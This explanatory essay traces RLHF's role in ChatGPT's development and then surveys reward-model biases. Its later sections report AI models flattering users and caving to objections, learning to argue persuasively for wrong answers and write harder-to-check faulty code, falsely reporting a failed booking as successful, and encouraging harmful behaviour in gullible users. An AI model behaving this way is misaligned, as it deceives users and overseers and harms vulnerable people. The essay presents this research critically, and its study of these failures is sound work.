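Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should ask whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. People sometimes answer without having an opinion or form one on the spot from cues in the question, and they interpret identical questions differently. In two RLHF datasets, the researchers found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings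 by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

These results complicate Schulman's distinction between noise and bias. If inconsistent answers are skewed in one direction, collecting more of them makes the average more precise without making it more accurate. However, Ghafouri and colleagues focused mainly on judgements about values. People may have firmer preferences about whether a reply helps them get their heating repaired.

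### What happens when researchers change the interface?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that researchers needed to study how different instructions and interfaces affect labelers' choices and the resulting model. In 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still described the effect of subtle interface changes on users as "not well-studied". Several experiments have changed how people give feedback but did not compare a chat with a text box.

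*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the most relevant one. Annotators chose between two responses to a conversation under three conditions, and the researchers measured how much the resulting labels improved a reward model's average score:

| What annotators had | Improvement |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a language model's notes on the task and the qualities to look for, with guidelines | 1.1 points |
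| The full procedure, with search engines and advanced language models | 3.2 points |

The same annotators worked under all three conditions, using separate but similar sets of comparisons. As Schulman's argument would predict, explaining the task made their labels more useful, but the improvement was small, and the annotators were already judging conversations. Tools for checking and analyzing the responses helped much more. Some of that gain may have come from annotators adopting the language models' opinions rather than from better judgment.

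*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a larger effect in a different setting. Ten experts trained systems by comparing their behavior with two tools, giving feedback for 21 minutes with each. One tool showed two examples at a time, and the other used a chart that grouped similar behaviors. Systems trained with the chart earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairwise comparison, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. The experts seem to have used the pairwise tool first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The tasks involved controlling a system's movements, so the experts didn't have to interpret a prompt.

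*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes DxHF, an interface for comparing text. It breaks each response into claims and highlights parts when the annotator hovers over them, which makes differences easier to find. This could help with two long replies about tenants' rights, but it would not show whether the writer wanted advice or a story.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that feedback reflects the interface as well as people's underlying preferences. It examines ways to lead people to choose as a training algorithm assumes they will, including changes to the interface, in tasks that involve a series of decisions. If labelers agreed more after a switch to chat, the new interface might have made the writer's wishes clearer, or it might just have given everyone the same expectation.

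### Judging one reply in a conversation

A reply in a conversation can also be harder to judge than a single completion, because its value can depend on what happens next. OpenAI told labelers evaluating InstructGPT that asking for clarification was helpful if an instruction was too confusing. But a labeler who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question without knowing whether the question will lead to a better answer.

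Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this way of labeling teaches models to guess. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini both assumed one meaning of "football" in an ambiguous question. They proposed letting each annotator answer the model's clarifying question, read its next reply, and only then decide which response was better.

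Suppose two people ask the same question about football, but one means the American game and the other means soccer. A direct answer about the American game satisfies one of them and scores 1/2. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for both scores 1, so training favors it. If both people had meant the American game, both responses would have scored 1. The method breaks such ties in favor of the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

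Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their method improved F1, a measure of how well the models' answers matched the ones users expected, by 4–5% compared with labels based on the first reply alone. A version that could also choose to answer directly was 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. Language models played the users, and the questions had short factual answers from existing datasets. The experiment shows that looking one exchange ahead can help, but not that human labelers undervalue clarifying questions.

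Looking further ahead makes it harder to tell which reply deserves the credit or blame. If a programmer gets six replies from an assistant and marks the whole conversation as a failure because the third named the wrong file, a simple training method would penalize the five good replies too. These errors tend to average out over enough conversations, but the model needs more data because the effects of all six replies are mixed together.

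Anthropic's method of choosing between two replies at every turn largely avoids this. Both replies follow the same conversation, so the choice depends only on the difference between them. However, labelers choose before they know where each reply will lead. Comparing finished conversations would let them see this, but the person's messages would soon differ too, since people respond to what the assistant has told them.

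To isolate the effect of a clarifying question, Zhang and colleagues had the same separate model write the final answer for every system that could ask one. A longer conversation would require simulating several continuations for each possible reply and averaging the results. That would take much more computation, and the results would depend on how realistically the simulated users behaved. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that most training data still covered single steps. He expected models to improve at long tasks if developers trained them on whole projects, judging either each step or only the final result.

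### Other reasons for a coherent assistant

If chat models did behave more sensibly, the reason may have been a stronger base model rather than easier labeling. OpenAI's chat assistant had a stronger base model than the original InstructGPT, and Schulman said that a stronger model may do the right thing in situations it wasn't specifically trained for.

A fairer comparison is with the instruction-following model that OpenAI released just before ChatGPT, also trained with reinforcement learning. Schulman thought that putting this model in a chat interface would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He remembered it as good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. If his estimate is right, chat data explains only part of ChatGPT's quality, though perhaps an important part. He also recalled that the first instruction-tuned versions of GPT-4, a stronger model,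 sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". This suggests that a strong base model isn't enough by itself, but those versions may also have needed more training of other kinds.

Chats may also be easier to judge because the people judging them have often written the prompts themselves. This was true of Anthropic's helpfulness data, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar procedure at Meta, where annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses using written criteria. This produced over a million comparisons. Someone who typed the message about the heating knows whether it was a request for help, but they would know this in a text box too, while a stranger reading the chat would not. Because these projects combined the chat format with labelers who wrote their own prompts, we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

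The base model may also have learned what an assistant is like from conversations in its pretraining text. Anthropic's prompted assistant played a helpful character before any labeler had compared its replies. Human feedback could then improve a character that was already recognizable. This explanation is compatible with Schulman's claim that chat is less confusing for the model, but it would hold even if chat were no easier for people to judge.

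### A test of the claim

Researchers could test the part of the claim about labelers fairly cheaply. They would collect real requests and ask each writer to note privately what they wanted. The requests should include unfinished stories and lists as well as questions, because a set of only questions would favor chat. A model would write two responses to each request. Labelers would be randomly assigned to see the same words either in a text box or as a chat, with the same instructions, and would choose the better response. The writers would also choose, in a randomly assigned format.

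The most important measure would be how often strangers chose the same response as the person who wrote the request. If chat makes people's wishes easier to understand, strangers should match the writer more often in the chat format. If they agree more with one another but no more with the writer, the format has only led them to the same assumption. If they match the writer poorly in both formats, having people judge responses to their own requests matters more than the choice of format.

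A study would need about 1,200 pairs of responses in each format to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in agreement from 73% to 78%. That is far fewer than the 118,000 comparisons Anthropic collected for helpfulness alone.

Testing the effect on the assistant would cost more. Researchers would train four copies of one base model on the same number of labels each. Two copies would learn from choices made in the text box and two from choices made in the chat. Within each pair, one copy would see its training data as plain text and the other as a transcript with marked speakers. New users would then compare the four assistants on their own requests. If labels from the chat produced better assistants in both formats, Schulman would be right that chat helps labelers. If marked transcripts produced better assistants with either set of labels, the benefit would come from how the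 model processes dialogue.

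## How did instruction following and chat combine in ChatGPT?

For much of 2022, OpenAI was separately developing two kinds of assistant, one that followed single instructions and one that held conversations. It later combined their training data. This order of events comes mainly from what Schulman told Patel in 2024. OpenAI's launch post and several interviews from 2023 support parts of his account, but much of it depends on his memory.

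### An assistant that stopped browsing

Schulman's team began the chat assistant as the conversational successor to WebGPT, based it on GPT-3.5, and worked on it for most of the year. Early versions could browse the web, but the team later emphasized this less because, Schulman told Patel, the model already knew so much that browsing "wasn't the most interesting thing about it."

This probably made training harder in one respect, because labelers no longer had quoted passages to check answers against, as WebGPT's had.

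The team let friends and family try the assistant. Schulman told Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, Berkeley, that the 30 or 40 testers basically liked it, "but no one really raved about it." For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT. One of them, Liam Fedus, remembered the test more favorably. He knew many people had already tried to build a general-purpose chatbot, but the test had given the team confidence that people might really enjoy this one.

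### GPT-4 and the return to chat

According to Schulman, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort at the time was its instruction-following models, because those were the ones customers used. Researchers therefore first tuned GPT-4 with the same methods. The results were sometimes amazing but too unreliable to release. Schulman told Patel that people "forgot about chat for a little while". He similarly told Manke that there was a lack of excitement about ChatGPT inside OpenAI because the company already had a much stronger model.

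In an interview before ChatGPT's release, Schulman told Chauhan, the host of the TalkRL podcast, that almost anything could be an instruction, including a request to continue a chat. On this view, conversation was one of many things an instruction-following model could do. Schulman did not yet draw the sharp contrast between chat and text completion that he drew in 2024, though he may not have been free to discuss an unreleased chat assistant.

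His team eventually returned to the chat assistant and mixed the instruction and chat datasets, hoping to combine the strengths of both. The table shows the evidence for each step.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | GPT-3.5 finishes training | OpenAI's launch post; Schulman's recollection |
| Most of 2022 | Schulman's team develops a chat assistant, at first with browsing | Schulman's recollection |
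| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training, and researchers tune it to follow instructions | Schulman's recollection |
| After that | The team mixes instruction and chat data | The launch post confirms the mixing; the timing is Schulman's recollection |
| The last few months before release | Outsiders test the chat assistant | Recollections of Schulman, Fedus and Leike |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The launch post |

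### The decision to release

Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern was factual accuracy, because the model tended to make things up. But InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so the team decided that ChatGPT would be good enough to release if it was more factual and safer than those. Limited evaluations suggested that it was a bit better in both respects, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

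Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use. People across the company and outside groups had tried to make ChatGPT misbehave. They found some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced the same kinds.

Comparing models this way leaves out how many people will use them. If a new model gives wrong answers 15% of the time instead of 20%, but people ask it ten times as many questions, they get seven and a half times as many wrong answers. Agarwal later acknowledged something like this when she told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made many known problems critical.

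Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, and that Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. (GPT-3 was about two years old, but GPT-3.5 had finished training that year.) Two months after its release, ChatGPT had over 30 million users, according to two people who knew the figures.

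### Putting both datasets into one format

OpenAI said in its launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". For supervised fine-tuning, labelers, called AI trainers, wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help them compose their responses.

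The suggestions would have saved time, and they may also have made the demonstrations easier to learn from, because a reply that begins as a model's suggestion is probably closer to something the model can already write. Schulman told Patel that a model has trouble fitting text written entirely by people, even very good text. He recommended several rounds of training in which people edit the model's own output.

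A trainer who plays both sides of a conversation has to invent the user's requests. The InstructGPT data helped because some of its prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI converted this data into dialogue, treating each instruction and its response as a short conversation, and mixed it with the new conversations so the model could learn from both.

OpenAI did not publish the details of the conversion. The table shows how it might have worked for three kinds of InstructGPT prompt.

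| Original prompt | Possible dialogue | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A request for ten science fiction books | The user sends the request and the assistant replies with a list | None |
| The first line of a story about a frog | The user sends the line and the assistant continues the story | The user hasn't said that they want more of the story |
| A script in which a person talks with a sarcastic chatbot | The user sends the whole script, or each line becomes a separate message | The assistant either writes the chatbot's next line for the user or plays the chatbot itself |

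Most of the data would have been as easy to convert as the first example. The other two examples show that the format can change what a model learns from the same words. In the frog example, the model learns that an assistant may continue a text without being asked. If OpenAI had left such prompts out, ChatGPT would have had less practice with them.

OpenAI collected comparisons from conversations between trainers and the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's replies at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. Suppose a conversation contains four chatbot replies and a trainer ranks four versions of the third. This gives six comparisons for that reply and none for the others. Anthropic's labelers would have compared two versions of each reply, giving four comparisons. OpenAI's method got more comparisons from each reading of a conversation but covered fewer points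 in it.

The launch post doesn't specify whether trainers ranked replies from their own conversations. If the conversations were other people's, the trainers had to infer what those people wanted, much as InstructGPT's labelers did, though the earlier messages would have given them more evidence of this.

OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, used them to train the assistant with PPO, and repeated the process several times. Jan Leike told Heaven that all the preference data went into one training run and that much of it was the same kind used for InstructGPT. The data also covered behavior specific to an assistant. For example, ChatGPT was supposed to make clear that it was an AI system, refuse requests it shouldn't fulfill, and ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear.

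When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it acknowledged that its models still usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking the user. This may be partly because trainers ranked single messages.

OpenAI did not publish the size of either the conversation dataset or the older instruction dataset, or the proportions in which it mixed them. It is therefore hard to tell how much each contributed to ChatGPT's behavior.

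### Teaching the model what it could not do

Early versions of the chat assistant claimed abilities they did not have. Schulman told Patel that the model would think it could send an email or call an Uber, and when asked to send an email, it would reply that it had. This is a natural mistake for a model playing a helpful assistant, since human assistants do send emails. A drawback of giving a model a familiar role is that the role can include tasks a text-only program can't do.

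The team wrote a small number of examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked a particular ability. Schulman thought there were about 30 but didn't remember exactly. The team mixed them with the rest of the training data, and the model also stopped claiming many abilities that the examples didn't cover.

So few examples may have been enough because they all showed that the assistant could only write text. A model that learned this from an example about email might also infer that it couldn't order a taxi or make a phone call. This would fit the view that later training mostly teaches a model how to use what it learned earlier.

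However, the evidence is one person's memory of an unpublished result, and other training encouraged the same behavior. Leike told Heaven that the assistant was not supposed to claim abilities it didn't have, and that the preference data covered this. He also said that nobody deliberately put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters ranked replies containing it highly. Agarwal thought the raters had come to see it as good practice for a model not to pretend to be something it wasn't. The 30 examples may therefore have started the change, and thousands of rankings may have strengthened it.

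Teaching a model which factual questions it cannot answer correctly is much harder than teaching it which actions it cannot take. The assistant could never send an email, so it could give the same explanation every time, but it might have learned the date of one battle and not of another. Schulman told Chauhan that the instruction-following model had learned that it lacked information about current events, another limit that always applies. It also handled very familiar facts well, but had trouble with questions at the edge of its knowledge.

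Demonstrations can make this problem worse. OpenAI explained at launch that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, while a demonstration reflects what its writer knows. If a trainer gives the date of an obscure battle and the model hasn't learned that date, the demonstration trains it to state dates it hasn't learned. Writing "I don't know" about a battle that appears often in the model's training data teaches it to withhold an answer it could have given.

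Reinforcement learning can in principle do better, because people judge the model's own answers. But OpenAI pointed out that this training had "no source of truth", so the reward was only as accurate as the judgements behind it. Suppose an answer that looks right earns 1 point, an answer that a rater recognizes as wrong loses 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right and raters catch a share $c$ of wrong answers, the average reward for answering is

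$$p + (1-p)(1-2c)$$

If raters catch every error, the model should answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If they catch three-quarters of errors, it should answer whenever its chance is above one in three. If they catch only half, the formula reduces to $p$, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance.

A larger penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but OpenAI found that training the model to be more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly. Still, Schulman told Patel that the chat models were noticeably better at identifying their limits. This had excited him during development because it suggested that fairly simple methods could greatly reduce, though not eliminate, problems such as blatant hallucination.

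### How much was new?

The people who built ChatGPT did not present it as a technical breakthrough. Leike told Heaven that it was not fundamentally more capable than OpenAI's earlier models and that "the same basic models" had been on the API for almost a year. He must have meant models based on GPT-3.5, and since GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, "almost a year" is a little generous. (Heaven's article describes the InstructGPT of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had built that one on GPT-3.)

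Schulman said in the same article that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability between the models. He thought ChatGPT was more usable because it more readily inferred what people meant and they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Fedus also played down the technical advance, saying the team had only "added some conversational data and tuned the training process a bit", but he said this data turned out to have a big positive effect.

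These statements are compatible. A benchmark measures whether a model can solve a clearly stated problem, and most of that ability comes from the base model. Conversational data can make the same ability much easier to use for someone who states a problem badly and then corrects it. Schulman had told Chauhan before the release that the quality of preference data often matters more than the details of the algorithm, so "slight differences" in data collection could matter a good deal.

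OpenAI illustrated the change with a request to describe Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he had come in 2015 and was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the modern country. InstructGPT was known to accept false premises, so this looks like a real improvement, though OpenAI chose the example.

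Another example in the launch post shows ChatGPT making a mistake. A user pasted in code that didn't work as expected, and ChatGPT asked what it was supposed to do. After the user explained that an error was not showing up, ChatGPT suggested that the code never closed a certain channel, which is a connection for passing data between parts of a program. But the code already contained an instruction to close it. The conversational format had helped the user explain the problem, but ChatGPT still misread the code.

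### Could someone else have built it?

Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. "Not exactly," Schulman replied. He could not remember which models customers could fine-tune at the time. If GPT-3.5 had been one of them, he thought an outsider could have made something fairly close through several rounds of training, either with reinforcement learning or with people repeatedly correcting the model's output. He did not think training once on conversations written by people would have been enough.

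By this account, the main obstacles were getting access to a good enough base model and repeatedly collecting data. OpenAI had the base model by early 2022. Text-davinci-003 was also ready two days before ChatGPT's release, and Schulman thought it would have been a decent substitute in a chat interface. OpenAI could therefore have released a similar product somewhat earlier if it had made this a priority.

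### Would others have used RLHF anyway?

The success of ChatGPT also started an argument among AI safety researchers about whether their early work on RLHF had sped up AI development. In January 2023, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, defended the early work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitation learning worked nearly as well. He also thought that the more important RLHF became, the more certain it was that other people would have developed it.

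He applied this to ChatGPT in the discussion below the post. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He gave more weight to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT to talk directly with users and to make it easy for anyone to try. Many people also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. If they had not learned this from ChatGPT, he expected they would have learned it from GPT-4.

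Christiano also thought Schulman's team would have arrived at RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety research. Schulman already specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3. But Schulman told Manke that he "decided to jump on the bandwagon" after seeing the potential of the OpenAI safety team's work, so he adopted an existing method, even if he might have thought of it anyway.

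One critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* pointed out that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. DeepMind had used RLHF for GopherCite and Sparrow before ChatGPT came out, but not fully independently, because Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for tuning language models with human feedback, had moved to DeepMind and coauthored both papers. There is therefore little evidence of what would have happened without the original group. Still, three companies were using the method before ChatGPT made it famous, so by 2022 it no longer depended on any one of them.

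The critic also disagreed that supervised training would have worked about as well. He argued that writing good demonstrations for every situation would have taken much more work, and that it would have been harder to stop the model from making controversial statements, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations give developers more detailed control, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

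Both sides looked for evidence in OpenAI's API models. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, was only modestly better than the supervised text-davinci-002. Another participant had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better at this on the day it came out. But OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on conversations, so this does not show that reinforcement learning made ChatGPT better.

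Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". He took this as evidence that supervised training on chats was no substitute for RLHF, but he relied on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. OpenAI told Heaven that Bing used a next-generation OpenAI model that Microsoft had customized for search. Sydney therefore differed from ChatGPT in its base model and its purpose, and either difference could have contributed to its behavior.

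## What goes wrong when training rewards approval in a chat?

ChatGPT's training rewarded replies that people were likely to prefer, but people do not always prefer the better reply. If most judges overrate the same trait, such as length or confidence, the reward model learns to overrate it too. Reinforcement learning then strengthens that trait, whether or not the replies get better.

Schulman told TalkRL in 2022 that scoring responses too highly is worse than the errors a model ordinarily makes on unfamiliar data, because training steers the language model towards those responses.

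### Longer answers

Schulman gave length as his example of a bias that many raters share. He thought developers could keep a model from becoming verbose by telling raters to reward brevity.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations, trained a reward model on the comparisons that OpenAI had collected for WebGPT, and applied PPO. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then compared the rewards for answers of similar length before and after PPO, and found that only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything other than length. That share was 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange and 27% on conversations with computer-generated preferences.

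They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here $\mathrm{len}(y)$ is the length of answer $y$ and $L$ is a target length, which was 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1 point and an answer of 78 tokens earns 0.5. Language models acting as judges preferred answers from the model trained on this reward to the original model's answers 56% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained on human comparisons 58% of the time.

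This result reflects badly on the reward model, but it doesn't mean that the judges just counted words. The model trained with the formula wrote answers averaging only 118 tokens. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty had discouraged repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

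Removing the bias was difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's scores stopped rising with length. But its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little else from this dataset. Another change to its training halved the correlation between length and score without reducing accuracy, but no remedy worked in every setting. The researchers used existing comparisons, so they couldn't test Schulman's suggestion of changing the raters' instructions. The problem has persisted, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) still measures length bias in reward models with 8 billion parameters.

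### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It is harder to defend than length, since a long answer can at least contain more information. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer before the assistant answered.

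To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's labelers had made during conversations. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the labelers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

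Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply labelers preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, so labelers weren't simply rewarding flattery. But they had written the user's messages themselves, so a reply that agreed with the user usually agreed with the person judging it.

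Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and produced several kinds of reply to a user who believed them, including persuasive agreement, blunt correction, and correction with an explanation. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the blunt correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive agreement higher 45% of the time.

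Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers did not let them look anything up, so their errors came from being persuaded rather than from wanting agreement. Collecting more of these judgements would not necessarily remove the problem.

Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy that the researchers measured, but reinforcement learning with the same model increased some forms. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences were probably only one of its causes.

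### How a small bias grows

A six-point advantage sounds too small to matter much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explained how training can enlarge it. In theory, the model that best balances reward against the KL penalty gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\; e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the response's probability before this training, $r(x,y)$ is its reward, and $k$ is the strength of the optimization. A smaller KL penalty means a larger $k$.

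Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If labelers choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, the reward model scores it ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, higher. The formula then gives an agreement rate of 41% with $k=2$ and 83% with $k=10$. If the model had initially agreed only 1% of the time, $k=10$ would raise agreement to about 10%.

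Sycophancy can increase even when corrections get a higher reward on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 3. Agreeing replies average only 0.3. With $k=0.5$, agreement falls from 30% to 26%, but with $k=2$ it rises to 71%, because strong optimization concentrates on the few replies with very high scores. This may be one reason Sharma and colleagues got different results from different methods.

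In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement over correction and that this changed the models' behavior in every setup they tried. They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would prevent training from increasing sycophancy. To apply this penalty, developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, including base models and versions from later stages of training, to find the stage at which sycophancy appears. Base models rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training did so at least sometimes. Some of these versions had only had supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the sole cause.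 When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the versions with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

A model that changes its answer when a user objects isn't always wrong to do so, since the user may be right. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and pointed out that it measures whether an answer moves towards the user's view but doesn't evaluate how people perceive it. Some people may regard the same answer as polite or open-minded.

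### Did training make wrong answers more convincing?

Persuasion can mislead judges who have no stake in the answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two timed tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question answering had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

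For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two models' replies. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

The table shows how people's judgements changed after reinforcement learning. "Wrong outputs accepted" is the share of incorrect answers or programs that people judged correct.

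| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the models learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to make up more plausible evidence, including statistics. The incorrect programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on running tests, and some programs passed every test a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

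*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later critique by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, raises serious doubts about the story experiment. It reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could not identify correct answers. Because the model being trained could seldom work out the right answer either, arguing more persuasively was almost the only way for it to earn more reward.

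The critics repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer base model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

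The critics didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the models for the other two experiments. Wen and colleagues told them that they had deliberately limited the information available, since human evaluators often lack it too. This defense has some merit, because labelers did often judge ChatGPT's factual claims without sources. But a developer would not normally hide a story from a model and then ask about it. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

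### Training on simulated users

The critics did not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll had himself studied this incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model had new conversations and trained on the ones rated especially good or bad.

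In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returns an error the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. It sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

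In another scenario, simulated users talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few gullible ones rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else sound advice.

Even such a small group matters. If each user gives 1 point for the reply they like and 0 for the other, a model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, while one that gives everyone encouragement averages 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart can average 1.00, so training rewards it for treating them differently.

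Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this in two ways. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then discouraged more people from traveling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. A test that averages over many prompts can easily miss behavior directed at a few people.

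These experiments used simulated users, and the researchers chose scenarios in which they expected harmful replies to win approval. They described one scenario, in which users took harmful advice and then enjoyed the result, as unrealistic. The experiments therefore can't show how many real users would reward such replies, but they do show that a company can't rely on most users giving sensible feedback.

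### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a version of this problem with real users in April 2025, after updating GPT-4o, which ChatGPT had used for about a year. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably more flattering. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals in reinforcement learning, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favor agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping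 sycophancy in check.

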